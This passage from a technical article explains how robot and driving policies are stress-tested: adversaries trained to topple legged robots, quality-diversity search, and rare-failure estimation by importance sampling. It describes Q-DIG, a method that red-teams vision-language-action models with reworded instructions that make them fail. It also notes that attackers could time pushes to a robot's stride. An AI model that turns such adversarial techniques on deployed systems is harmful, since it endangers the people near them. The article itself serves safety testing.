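where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights. Shaking is measured by how fast the body rolls and pitches, and excess torque by how far the joint motors exceed their limits. The −1 makes a quick failure worth more than a slow one. Falls are rare at the start of training, so the other terms reward the adversary for getting closer to one.

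An adversary trained on this reward alone tends to flip its disturbances between their extremes, while real orientation errors drift. The researchers therefore subtracted a smoothness penalty:

penalty = λ × (product of the norms of the network's layers)

A layer's norm here is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its units. The product of the layers' norms limits how sharply the adversary's output can change when its inputs change. For example, if two layers have norms of 3 and 2, a change of 0.1 in the inputs can change the output by at most 0.6. In attacks on the stronger policy, the team also limited each disturbance to a tenth of its maximum value per 0.02-second step.

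In the first test, the robot used the simple policy to walk forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground in simulation, with pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard push tests used the same range of force: a constant random push, random pushes at regular intervals, maximum pushes in random directions, and a brief impact. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary made the robot fall every time. The 1,000 trials without a fall support a low failure rate for random pushes, but that rate does not apply to pushes timed to the robot's movements.

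People did little better than the standard tests. The team gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics a joystick and five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, using pushes and changes to its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and in their attacks the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to five changes a second, and without access to the joint readings, brought it down in 1.38 seconds on average. The adversary had an advantage because it had trained on the robot beforehand, but the result still suggests that engineers testing pushes by hand will overlook weaknesses.

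The stronger policy was harder to topple. Within the limits the researchers set, false orientation readings, commands or forces did not make it fall on their own, but any two of them together did. The researchers left forces out of the test on the real robot because they couldn't reproduce them accurately. Orientation errors of up to 3° combined with changing commands made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground, as in simulation, and the testers stopped the run before it hit the floor. With the errors scaled down to 2°, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in the real test. Motion-capture measurements had shown that the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3° on flat indoor ground.

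The errors are therefore realistic in size, but the attack may still be unlikely. Unlike in adaptive stress testing, the adversary is not rewarded for choosing probable disturbances, and the study does not estimate how often such a sequence would arise by chance. The same kind of adversary also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 robot running a conventional controller that plans its movements from a physical model, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

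### Why reversing the robot's reward did not work

A common way to build an adversary is to give it the negative of the robot's reward. Shi and colleagues tried this, and the adversary failed to make the robot fall. Most of a walking robot's reward depends on how well it walks, including how closely it follows the commanded speed, how high it lifts its feet and how much torque it uses. The adversary can therefore do well by making the robot walk badly. A fall can even reduce the adversary's reward, because a fallen robot scores zero while a staggering one keeps collecting penalties. If the robot loses 1 point for each step of bad walking, the adversary gains 500 points from 500 steps of staggering but only 50 from a fall at step 50.

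Removing the −1 penalty for each step without a failure also kept the adversary from causing falls. Without the terms for tilt and shaking, it still succeeded but needed 650 training iterations instead of 240, and without the torque term it needed 720. An adversary for a delivery robot would also need a carefully designed reward. If the robot is rewarded mostly for speed, an adversary trained on the negative of that reward may learn to delay the robot but never to put a person in its path.

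### Retraining and attacking again

The researchers then continued training the stronger policy in simulation. In each run, the policy had a 5% chance of meeting the learned adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept the chance low because the adversary makes robots fall so easily that meeting it often could make the policy too conservative.

A newly trained adversary could not topple the retrained policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The policy also withstood this second attack on the real robot while an operator disturbed it further. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one recovered. Retraining hardly changed ordinary walking, as the average error in following commands changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 m/s across four kinds of terrain. Since the robot still moved at the commanded speed,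 it seems to have become better at keeping its balance, with little sign of added caution.

The failed attack shows only that this adversary found no failure within these limits. A new adversary with wider limits might still find one, as an experiment with the simple policy illustrates. The researchers first let the adversary push the robot sideways in only one direction, and retrained the policy on those pushes. They then trained a new adversary that could push from either side. It toppled the robot again, mainly by pushing from the side the first adversary could not use.

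In a second version, the policy had trained only on pushes from roughly in front or behind. The first adversary could push from any direction but converged on one side. Retraining made the robot steadier against those pushes but left it weak against pushes from the other side, which a second adversary found. After a second round of retraining, the robot resisted both much better. The repeated search worked because the adversary could push from either side. If the tester had never allowed pushes from the second side, every later attack would have failed and the robot would have appeared safe.

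### Work since 2024

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also trains an adversary against a legged robot, a simulated ANYmal, and *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one against ANYmal and another quadruped, Aliengo. The first paper goes back to giving the adversary the reverse of the robot's reward, partly to avoid designing a separate reward by hand. The robot earns reward for forward speed and loses some for torque. A fallen robot makes no forward progress, so reversing this reward probably gives the adversary a stronger incentive to cause falls than it had in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

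*Keep on Going* (2025) applies selective adversarial training to the motion skills of humanoid robots. Security researchers are also interested, because an attacker could use the same sequences that expose weaknesses to a tester. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) suggests that an attacker could read a robot's stride from video and time small disturbances to the moments when the robot is least stable. The survey proposes that defences also account for those moments. Shi and colleagues compared kinds of disturbance rather than phases of the stride, so how much timing alone would help an attacker is still untested.

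## Finding many different failures

A search that only minimizes the danger score tends to return the same failure repeatedly. At the blind corner, the lowest possible score under the 0.3 m rule is −0.30 m, and the search reaches it once the person appears close enough for the fast robot to hit them. Scenarios with milder scores can't improve on that, so the search returns near-copies with the person at 0.6 m, 0.5 m and 0.4 m. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used CMA-ES to look only for failures, and the resulting scenarios clustered around a few configurations. Restarting the search elsewhere helps only if the new starting point leads to a different failure.

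Repetition matters for training. The legged robot that Shi and colleagues retrained on pushes from one side stayed weak against pushes from the other.

The worst case can also be uninformative. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, give the example of an assistive robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The worst case is a person who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way. This case is easy to find and unlikely to happen. A tester would rather know how unsteady the steering can get before the robot fails.

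### A worst case for every cell

Quality-diversity search looks for the most dangerous scenario of each kind. The tester first chooses behaviour measures, which are a few numbers that describe a run and should vary across the failures. Dividing each measure into intervals produces a grid of cells. For each cell, an archive stores only the most dangerous scenario found so far.

A widely used algorithm of this type is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It fills some cells with random scenarios and then repeats the following round:

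1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its scenario.
2. Change the copy slightly.
3. Run it, and record its danger score and behaviour measures.
4. Find the cell that matches those measures. Store the new scenario if the cell is empty or if the new scenario is more dangerous than the one already there.

Suppose the fast robot can brake at 1.5 m/s² on a dry floor but only at 1 m/s² on a polished one. The two measures are the type of floor and how far ahead the person appears. After a few random runs, the archive holds these robustness values:

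| Floor | Person at 0.5–0.9 m | Person at 0.9–1.3 m | Person at 1.3–1.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | −0.30 m | −0.15 m | +0.05 m |
| Polished | empty | −0.30 m | empty |

In the next round, the algorithm picks the run that scored +0.05 m, where the person appeared 1.40 m ahead on a dry floor. It moves the person to 1.65 m and makes the floor polished. The robot now needs about 1.43 m to stop, so the robustness is about −0.08 m. MAP-Elites keeps this mild failure because its cell is empty, whereas an ordinary optimiser would discard it because it already has two collisions. The failure is worth keeping because on a dry floor the robot would have obeyed the rule at that distance with 0.30 m to spare. If a later round puts the person at 1.50 m on the polished floor, the score is about −0.23 m and the new scenario replaces this one in the cell.

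Mild failures also give the search more places to start from. In one of Mouret and Clune's experiments, which evolved small neural networks, the best network found by MAP-Elites outperformed the best one found by an algorithm that optimized only for performance. Mouret and Clune describe their data as preliminary.

In the corner example, both measures are scenario parameters, so a tester could run every cell. Mouret and Clune consider MAP-Elites unnecessary in such cases. The algorithm becomes useful when a measure is known only after the run, such as the robot's speed at impact. It needs many runs, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. The grid also grows quickly as measures are added, and six measures with ten intervals each make a million cells. Some versions replace the grid with a Voronoi division, which lets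 the tester fix the number of cells.

### Joysticks and instructions

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used MAP-Elites to test software that predicts which bottle a person is steering a robot arm towards and helps the arm get there. The search varied the bottles' positions and the errors in the simulated person's steering. It scored each run by how long the arm took, up to 10 seconds, and sorted the runs by two measures: the distance between the two bottles and how far the steering strayed from the best path.

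MAP-Elites found diverse failures more effectively than random sampling or CMA-ES. Random sampling did poorly because it rarely placed the two bottles very close together or very far apart. The researchers were surprised that the arm never reached the correct bottle when the two were in line in front of the robot, even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly. They reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm steered by a person, and traced the failures to details of the software rather than to the simulator.

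The same approach works for varying the wording of instructions. Q-DIG, the method Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) present in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, searches for instructions that describe a task accurately but still make a VLA model fail. For example, a robot that can follow "push Coke can" might fail when told to "gently nudge the soda can!"

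Q-DIG's archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as slang, rare words, unneeded adverbs and step-by-step directions. In each round, a vision-language model looks at the starting scene and rewrites a stored instruction in a chosen style. The robot policy tries the new wordings in simulation, and a language model judges which style each one actually has. The score is

score = *s* × (1 − *s*)

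where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. It peaks at 0.25 when half the runs fail, and it is zero when all of them succeed or all of them fail. Srikanth and colleagues chose it to discourage wordings so strange that they no longer describe the task. The drawback is that an accurate wording that fails every time also scores zero, so one that fails only occasionally will replace it.

On ten tasks in the LIBERO simulator, Q-DIG filled 97% of the cells on average. Plain rephrasing filled 36%, and an earlier method that selects wordings only by whether they cause failure filled 33%. This comparison favours Q-DIG because only Q-DIG aimed at those eight styles. All three methods produced about equally varied instructions when measured by how few words and phrases the instructions shared. In a study, 40 people ranked Q-DIG's wordings as the most human-like on average, although separate ratings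 showed no clear difference between them and plain rephrasing.

The team then fine-tuned three VLA models on existing demonstrations paired with the new wordings. The success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, rose from 64% to 89% on Q-DIG wordings kept out of training but fell from 97% to 94% on the original instructions. Across all the test instructions, a copy trained on wordings from the earlier method succeeded more often (87% compared with 82%), so filling more cells did not produce the best model overall. With one wording, a real arm failed in all ten attempts to push a can, then succeeded in seven after fine-tuning. All these results measure task success, so they don't show whether the robot became safer.

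### Sampling failures and repairs

A different way to avoid repetition is to draw failures at random from a distribution that favours them. In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) sample a scenario *y* for a policy or design *x* with probability

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*J*(*x*, *y*))

where ∝ means "proportional to", *p*₀(*y*) is how plausible the scenario is, and *J* is the cost of the run, which is higher for worse outcomes. They sample repaired policies in the same way, but favour a low average cost over the failures found so far:

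*p*(*x* | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) × exp(−average of *J*(*x*, *y*ᵢ))

RADIUM, the 2024 successor by Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, adds a threshold *J*\*, the cost at which a run counts as a failure:

failures: *p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × exp(−[*J*\* − *J*(*x*, *y*)]₊)

repairs: *p*(*x* | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) × exp(−average of [*J*(*x*, *y*ᵢ) − *J*\*]₊)

Here [*z*]₊ is a smoothed version of "*z* if positive, otherwise zero", and *p*₀(*x*) favours policies close to the original.

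The threshold changes which failures come up most often. Suppose the threshold is 5, and one failure has a cost of 5 while another has a cost of 9 but is a tenth as plausible. The 2023 formula draws the higher-cost failure about five times as often as the more plausible one. RADIUM instead draws the more plausible one nearly four times as often, because cost beyond the threshold adds little weight.

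Neither formula excludes safe runs. If one pass in 10,000 is a failure, RADIUM's formula gives ordinary passes more total weight than failures unless the ordinary passes' cost is roughly 9 or more below the threshold, since exp(9.2) is about 10,000. How an engineer scales the cost therefore affects how many of the samples are failures.

RADIUM alternates between the two formulas. Each round samples policies that handle the current failures, then samples new failures for those policies, because the old ones become out of date as the policies change. Early rounds sample mostly by plausibility, and later rounds give more weight to cost. This gradual change reduces the risk of settling on one kind of failure too early.

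The sampler proposes a change to a scenario or policy, then accepts or rejects it based mainly on how it affects the probability of that scenario or policy. One version proposes random changes. The other uses gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the robot's performance. It takes a step in the promising direction and adds random noise, which lets it move away from a failure it has already found. This version needs a simulator that can calculate gradients. For robots with cameras, the program that draws the images must support gradients too, and Dawson and colleagues had to write their own. In a simulated road intersection, calculating gradients raised the time for one run from 2.2 to 6.7 seconds.

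Dawson and colleagues compared RADIUM with three alternatives:

- training on a fixed set of random scenarios
- alternating between improving the policy and using gradients to find the worst scenarios
- finding failures with a reinforcement-learning adversary that needs no gradients

They tested the resulting policies on 1,000 scenarios, sampled according to how plausible they were. In tasks without cameras, such as flying drones in formation, the gradient-based methods did better than the others, and each version of RADIUM outperformed the methods most comparable to it. In the earlier study, sampling with gradients had reached costs up to ten times lower than sampling without them.

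Gradients helped less in tasks with cameras, where the gradient search for worst cases did no better than the reinforcement-learning adversary, possibly because objects that hide one another make the gradients unreliable. Both versions of RADIUM still achieved low failure rates, and the version with gradients did better on some tasks. The team attributes that advantage to the accept-or-reject step, which can discard large moves caused by bad gradients.

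The team also tested a driving policy on a one-tenth-scale car that had to overtake two others. Repair reduced the policy's failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% in 1,000 simulated trials, and from 25% to 5% in 20 trials on the real car. The drop on the real car, from five failures to one, could be due to chance. The original policy's five failures are also far more than a 4.4% failure rate would predict, so the policy probably looked safer in simulation than it was.

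In a simulated example of the same task, the repaired policy drove less aggressively and avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. This is caution as defined here, but the policy also gave up the manoeuvre that the task required.

### The edge between success and failure

Boundary search maps where success turns into failure instead of collecting separate failures. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) applied it to a scripted program that picks up objects and puts them down. The tool, RoboGate, is open source.

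The first stage spread 20,000 simulated trials evenly over the parameter ranges. Half used a Franka arm and varied eight parameters: friction, mass, centre of mass, size, joint error, number of obstacles, shape and placement. The other half used a UR5e arm with a suction gripper and varied five. For the Franka, the program then divided each continuous parameter into ten intervals and kept the range where 30% to 70% of trials succeeded. A second stage ran 10,000 more trials inside the combined ranges, reserving 30% of these trials for slippery, heavy objects.

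The result is a formula for the friction at which the Franka succeeds half the time with an object of mass *m* kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

The formula gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although the paper's text states 0.62 for the 1 kg object. An engineer could use such a formula to decide which objects the robot should refuse.

The second stage was less focused than its name suggests. Only 31.1% of its trials fell in the zone of 30% to 70% success, while Kim expected about 40% from sampling evenly within the narrowed ranges. One likely reason is that each interval's success rate averages over the other parameters. If trials at a certain friction always succeed with light objects and always fail with heavy ones, the interval can average 50% success even though none of its trials is near the boundary.

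Kim also fitted a model to predict failures. The chance that it ranked a random failed trial as riskier than a random successful one rose from 75.4% to 78.0% with the second-stage data. The improved model learned from twice as many Franka trials, so the gain may come from the amount of data rather than from where the trials were placed.

Boundary search also needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. Seven VLA models failed all 68 of RoboGate's separate test scenarios, which leaves no boundary to map. One of them had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in LIBERO, and Kim attributes its failure in RoboGate to the change of simulator.

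### Judging coverage

Each method needs some way to tell how much of the problem it has explored, but they count different things.

| Work | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mouret and Clune | Share of the cells that can be filled that a run fills | Highest for MAP-Elites, then random sampling |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Share of eight wording styles with at least one instruction | 97% in LIBERO, 91% in a second simulator |
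| Dawson and colleagues | Failure rate of the repaired policy on random scenarios | 0.6% for the simulated car |
| Kim | Share of second-stage trials near the boundary | 31.1% |

None of these figures can prove that no failures remain. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may be empty because it is impossible to fill or because the search missed it. Their related measure of reliability leaves out cells that no run of any algorithm filled, so a failure that every algorithm missed does not lower the score.

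The search can also lose failures because each cell keeps only the most severe one. Suppose the polished-floor cell already holds the scenario that scored −0.23 m. The search then finds a scenario in which glare from the floor delays the robot's reaction to a person at a similar distance, with a score of −0.10 m. Both scenarios belong in the same cell, so the algorithm discards the milder glare failure, even though better brakes would not fix it. Adding glare as a measure would separate the two, but the tester would have to suspect glare first. Zhao and colleagues avoid some of this guesswork by using the policy's internal signals to define the cells. However, they compress the signals to two numbers that preserve only about half of the variation, so different situations can still share a cell.

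Random testing does not depend on a choice of cells, but 1,000 random scenarios will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

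## Estimating how often a rare failure happens

A search can find a failure without showing how common it is. Shi and colleagues' attacks on a walking robot, for example, don't give the rate of falls in ordinary use, because the adversary chose its pushes to cause falls. Their random pushes don't give it either, because they came from a test design instead of records of real pushes.

The rate matters when engineers decide what to train on. At the blind corner, slowing down adds 4 seconds to every pass and a collision counts as 1,000 seconds of delay, so slowing down is worthwhile only if a person steps out too close on more than 1 pass in 250. Slowing down could be right for a busy hospital corridor but a waste of time in a little-used store room. Liu and Feng (2022) describe the same problem for cars in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Overestimating how often other road users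 do something dangerous could make a car too conservative, while underestimating it could lead to unexpected failures.

### Changing the odds and correcting for them

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real operation, and let fail(*x*) be 1 if the robot fails in it and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

μ = sum over *x* of *p*(*x*) × fail(*x*)

Plain sampling draws *N* scenarios from *p* and reports the share that fail. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of μ, is

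relative error = √((1 − μ) / (μ*N*))

When μ = 1/10,000, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about a million runs, of which about 100 end in a collision. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that a failure rate of one in a billion requires 10^11 runs for the same relative error.

Importance sampling draws the scenarios from a different distribution *q*, called the proposal distribution, which makes failures more common. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by *q*(*x*) leaves μ unchanged:

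μ = sum over *x* of *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × fail(*x*)

The ratio in square brackets is the scenario's weight. The sum is now an average over scenarios drawn from *q*, so the tester can estimate it from *N* such runs:

estimate = (1/*N*) × sum over runs of weight × fail

At the blind corner, suppose the proposal makes the person step out in half the runs instead of one in 10,000. Each collision then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the person appears in 53 of 100 runs and the fast robot hits them every time, the estimate is 53 × 0.0002 / 100, or 1.06 in 10,000. A single run contributes either 0.0002 or nothing, with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.0001, the same as μ. Averaging 100 runs reduces the relative error to 10%, which plain sampling needed a million runs to reach.

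A proposal that made the person appear every time would do better still. Every collision would have a weight of 0.0001, and a single run would give the exact answer. In general, the best proposal draws only failures, in proportion to how likely each one is:

*q*\*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × fail(*x*) / μ

A tester can't use this formula directly, because it contains the unknown μ and requires knowing every failure in advance. Practical methods try to approximate it.

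### A precise answer that is far too low

Suppose the fast robot also has a fault the tester doesn't know about. On 3 passes in 10,000, a low trolley rolls out of the side corridor and the robot's sensors miss it. The true collision rate is now 4 in 10,000. The tester uses the same proposal, which puts a person in half the runs and leaves everything else at its natural frequency. In 100 runs, the chance of meeting a trolley is about 1.5%. So more than 98% of the time, the tester reports about 1 collision in 10,000, with a standard error of 10%, when the true rate is four times that.

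In the remaining cases, a trolley appears in a run with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 2 in 100, which is 50 times too high. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, as long as the proposal gives some probability to every possible failure. The estimate from a single test can still be far off.

Corso, Kim and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright despite random torques. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, and it falls in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. With one learned proposal and 50,000 runs, their better algorithm tended to find falls in only one direction, and its estimates were 51% too low on average. Ten repetitions gave nearly the same wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so repeating the test would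 not have revealed the error. With two proposals, each of which could specialise in one direction, the estimates were only 4% too low on average.

The proposal can also miss failures because the tester built it for a different policy. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated car in overtaking scenarios. Their proposal came from a stand-in model that drove more cautiously than the car, and the estimate never converged to the true crash rate, probably because the proposal left out scenarios in which only the less cautious car crashes. A proposal that combined normal, aggressive and conservative stand-ins gave the right rate for all three cars they tested. It needed 4.5 million tests for the first car, compared with 123 million for plain sampling, and adjusting the mixture to that car cut this to 2.8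 million. The same problem could arise after retraining if engineers test the new policy with a proposal designed around the old policy's weaknesses.

One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs from the natural distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much one surprising failure can distort the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this technique, which it calls defensive sampling, to estimate the error rates of language models. Defensive sampling would not have found the trolley, since half of the tester's runs already followed the natural distribution. Corso, Kim and colleagues saw no improvement from it either, possibly because natural sampling almost never produced a failure.

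The method in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) looks for the separate kinds of failure before estimating how often failures happen. It trains a neural network on earlier runs to predict which scenarios are dangerous. The method then finds the most likely scenario in the predicted danger region, excludes the part of the region beyond that point, and repeats until none of the region remains. The proposal has a cluster of scenarios around each point found. In a driving test, the method reached a 10% relative error with 43 times fewer runs than plain sampling. However, it relies on the neural network, which can't be expected to recognise a kind of failure that was absent from the earlier runs.

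### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal in stages, starting from the natural distribution:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal and run them.
2. Sort the runs by danger score.
3. Treat the most dangerous tenth, say, as failures for now. If more than a tenth are real failures, use all of the real failures instead.
4. Fit the next proposal to these scenarios, counting each one by its weight.
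5. Repeat, and finally use the weighted runs to estimate the failure probability.

For an example with a graded danger score, suppose a person now steps out on every pass. The distances follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The fast robot breaks the 0.3 m rule if the person appears closer than 1.35 m, which happens on about 1 pass in 2,000. If the method adjusts only the mean, large batches would move it roughly as follows:

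| Batch | Mean distance in the proposal | Runs treated as failures | Mean of the next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 m | closer than 2.36 m | 2.12 m |
| 2 | 2.12 m | closer than 1.48 m | 1.34 m |
| 3 | 1.34 m | closer than 1.35 m | 1.22 m |

With the final proposal, about 60% of runs are failures. Like the cross-entropy method, CMA-ES moves a cloud of scenarios towards danger, but it would keep moving them towards a person appearing at zero distance. The cross-entropy method stops at 1.22 m because its weights reflect that closer appearances are much less likely in reality, and a good estimate needs mostly the common failures.

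The method has the same weakness as a single cloud. In the pendulum experiment, a version with one proposal distribution underestimated the failure rate by about half.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting can estimate the rare probability in the same example without any proposal, by breaking the rare event into a chain of more common ones. The person is closer than 2.36 m in one pass in ten, closer than 1.84 m in one in ten of those, closer than 1.45 m in one in ten of those, and closer than 1.35 m in 48% of those. The estimated probability of a pass closer than 1.35 m is the product, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.48, or 4.8 in 10,000.

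To estimate each factor, the algorithm keeps the runs that reached the current level, makes many copies and varies them. When disturbances unfold step by step, it can save the simulator's state when a run reaches a level and continue from there many times with new disturbances. If all the runs were independent, a relative error of 10% would take about 2,800 runs per level, or about 11,000 in total, compared with about 207,000 for plain sampling. Copies of the same run resemble one another, so the algorithm needs more than 11,000 runs in practice.

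Splitting needs a danger score that rises as the system approaches failure. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCARCE* that subset simulation, a common form of splitting, relies on a hand-designed score, which requires detailed knowledge of how the system fails. They replace it with a score learned from a neural network's internal signals. A failure that comes without warning, such as a camera suddenly cutting out, has no intermediate danger levels for splitting to use.

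### Proposals that react to the robot

Disturbances that change throughout a run cause a further difficulty, because the weight of the run is the product of the weights of all its steps. Take the person in the adaptive stress testing example, who steps in each of four directions with probability 0.01 at every time step and otherwise stands still. A simple proposal might raise each of these steps to 0.05, which lowers standing still from 0.96 to 0.80. Suppose a collision needs two steps. During the fast approach, which lasts 20 time steps, the weight of such a collision is

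(0.01/0.05)² × (0.96/0.80)^18 ≈ 1.1

so the proposal has made this collision slightly rarer than it is naturally. During the slow approach, which lasts 60 time steps, the weight is about 1,600, and one such failure would swamp the estimate. Changing the odds only at the two moments that matter would give a weight of 0.04 in both cases.

A proposal can do this if it takes the current situation into account. When the disturbances are the only source of chance, the ideal probability of disturbance *a* in situation *s* is

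*q*\*(*a* | *s*) = *p*(*a* | *s*) × (chance of failure after *a*) / (chance of failure from *s*)

If the chance of a collision is 0.002 now and 0.1 once the person steps left, the proposal should raise the probability of that step from 0.01 to 0.5. When no disturbance changes the chance of failure, the formula keeps the natural probabilities. The chances of failure are unknown, so the algorithm must learn them from the runs.

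Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) do this in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, updating the proposal after every time step instead of after every run. In a small grid world where moving lava made a program fail about 4 times in 1,000, their estimate settled after 552 runs on average, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. The pendulum algorithms also learned proposals of this kind, but in early trials they failed when the adversary had to control many quantities at once.

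Language models pose a similar problem, since each word they output depends on the words before it. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build a proposal by altering the model's parameters until the rare output becomes common. They tested the approach on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion.

### The curse of rarity

Learning such a proposal is hard because most runs contain nothing useful. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity". It affects driving policies as well as the adversaries that test them.

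A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters along a gradient, which training estimates from a batch of runs. Suppose each ordinary pass pushes a parameter up or down by 1 at random, so these pushes cancel out on average, while the one critical pass in 10,000 always pushes it up by 1. The true average push is then 0.0001. The random error after *N* passes is about 1/√*N*, so it takes 100 million passes for the error to shrink to the size of the true average push. If training ignores the ordinary passes, the error falls to about 0.01/√*N*, and 10,000 passes are enough.

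The 2022 version of the paper generalizes this result. If a share ρ of the data is critical, the variance of the gradient is at least 1/ρ times as large when using all the data as when using only the critical part. The proof assumes that gradients from critical and ordinary data are typically about the same size, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training. They also warn against keeping only the crashes, because a policy also needs near misses, which show which actions avoided a crash.

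The curse can prevent a robot from learning caution even when caution would earn more reward on average. If the penalty for a collision at the blind corner were 100,000 instead of 1,000, slowing down would be the better policy. But a robot that practised for 1,000 passes at natural odds would probably never meet the person, and so never learn to slow down.

### Dense reinforcement learning for driving tests

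Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) apply the remedy to testing in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They simulate traffic that behaves as recorded drivers do, except that at selected moments one car may make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of that manoeuvre, and they give each crash an importance weight to correct for the altered probability.

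To train the network, the method first estimates how likely a crash is within a short time, such as the next second. It discards every time step at which this criticality measure is zero and joins the remaining steps, so that the result of a run affects only the decisions made at critical moments. The penalty for a crash grows with its weight, so the network learns to produce crashes with small weights, which make the estimate of the crash rate more stable.

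The researchers first compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. The dense version discarded 80.5% of runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. It learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version, which was otherwise identical, made no progress.

They then counted the tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30% either way, at 90% confidence:

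| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

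On the two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 runs in the trained traffic, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in natural traffic. The researchers checked the weighted results against 234 million runs in natural traffic. The overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speeds at impact all matched within the precision of the test.

For the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on real roads while the other cars existed only in simulation. Nobody could drive the 25 million ordinary tests needed to confirm the result, so the evidence for accuracy comes from the simulated experiments. With only 117 or 156 tests, a kind of crash that the trained traffic seldom provokes could also go unseen, like the trolley. One variant of the method, which collected its training data with the latest version of the network, underestimated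 the crash rate in simulation. The researchers corrected this by collecting the data with a fixed policy.

### Where the probabilities come from

Feng and colleagues took the natural odds from recordings of human drivers. Even for roads, their study mainly covers how other vehicles move and the shape of the road, and they suggest that adding weather would require more large-scale data. Homes and factories have far fewer such records, so robot researchers usually have to choose the distribution themselves.

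*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports importance-weighted failure rates for two robots. A simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 runs before further training. The researchers took the terrain from a grid of 10,000 cells they had defined, so the failure rate is for that grid and could be very different in a building with different floors.

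Their other robot was a real arm that picked up a banana and put it down. Its weighted failure rate before further training was 11.15%, based on 50 trials. Because some trials had much larger weights than others, the 50 gave only as much information as about 12 equally weighted trials (the effective sample size). One failure in 12 trials is 8%, so the estimate is very rough. Separately, He and colleagues use weights from the same ratio to correct their training data.

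More simulation can't correct a wrong assumption about the hazards. If the tester assumes that a person steps out at the blind corner on 1 pass in 10,000, but the real rate is 1 in 2,000, the true collision rate is five times the estimate. Small errors in the shape of a distribution can matter as much. In the example with distances averaging 3.0 m, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 m to 0.6 m makes failures six times as common. The tester can at least reweight the existing runs under several plausible distributions and report the range of results, provided that the proposal distribution covered the failures that matter under each one.

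Measuring the hazard requires observing the real corridor, and importance sampling can't reduce the number of real passes needed. Estimating to within 10% how often someone steps out 0.6 m ahead takes about a million real passes, as many as plain sampling takes in simulation. A fleet that makes 10,000 passes a day would need 100 days, and it could collect the data at the slower speed without hitting anyone.

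## Training on hazards more often than they occur

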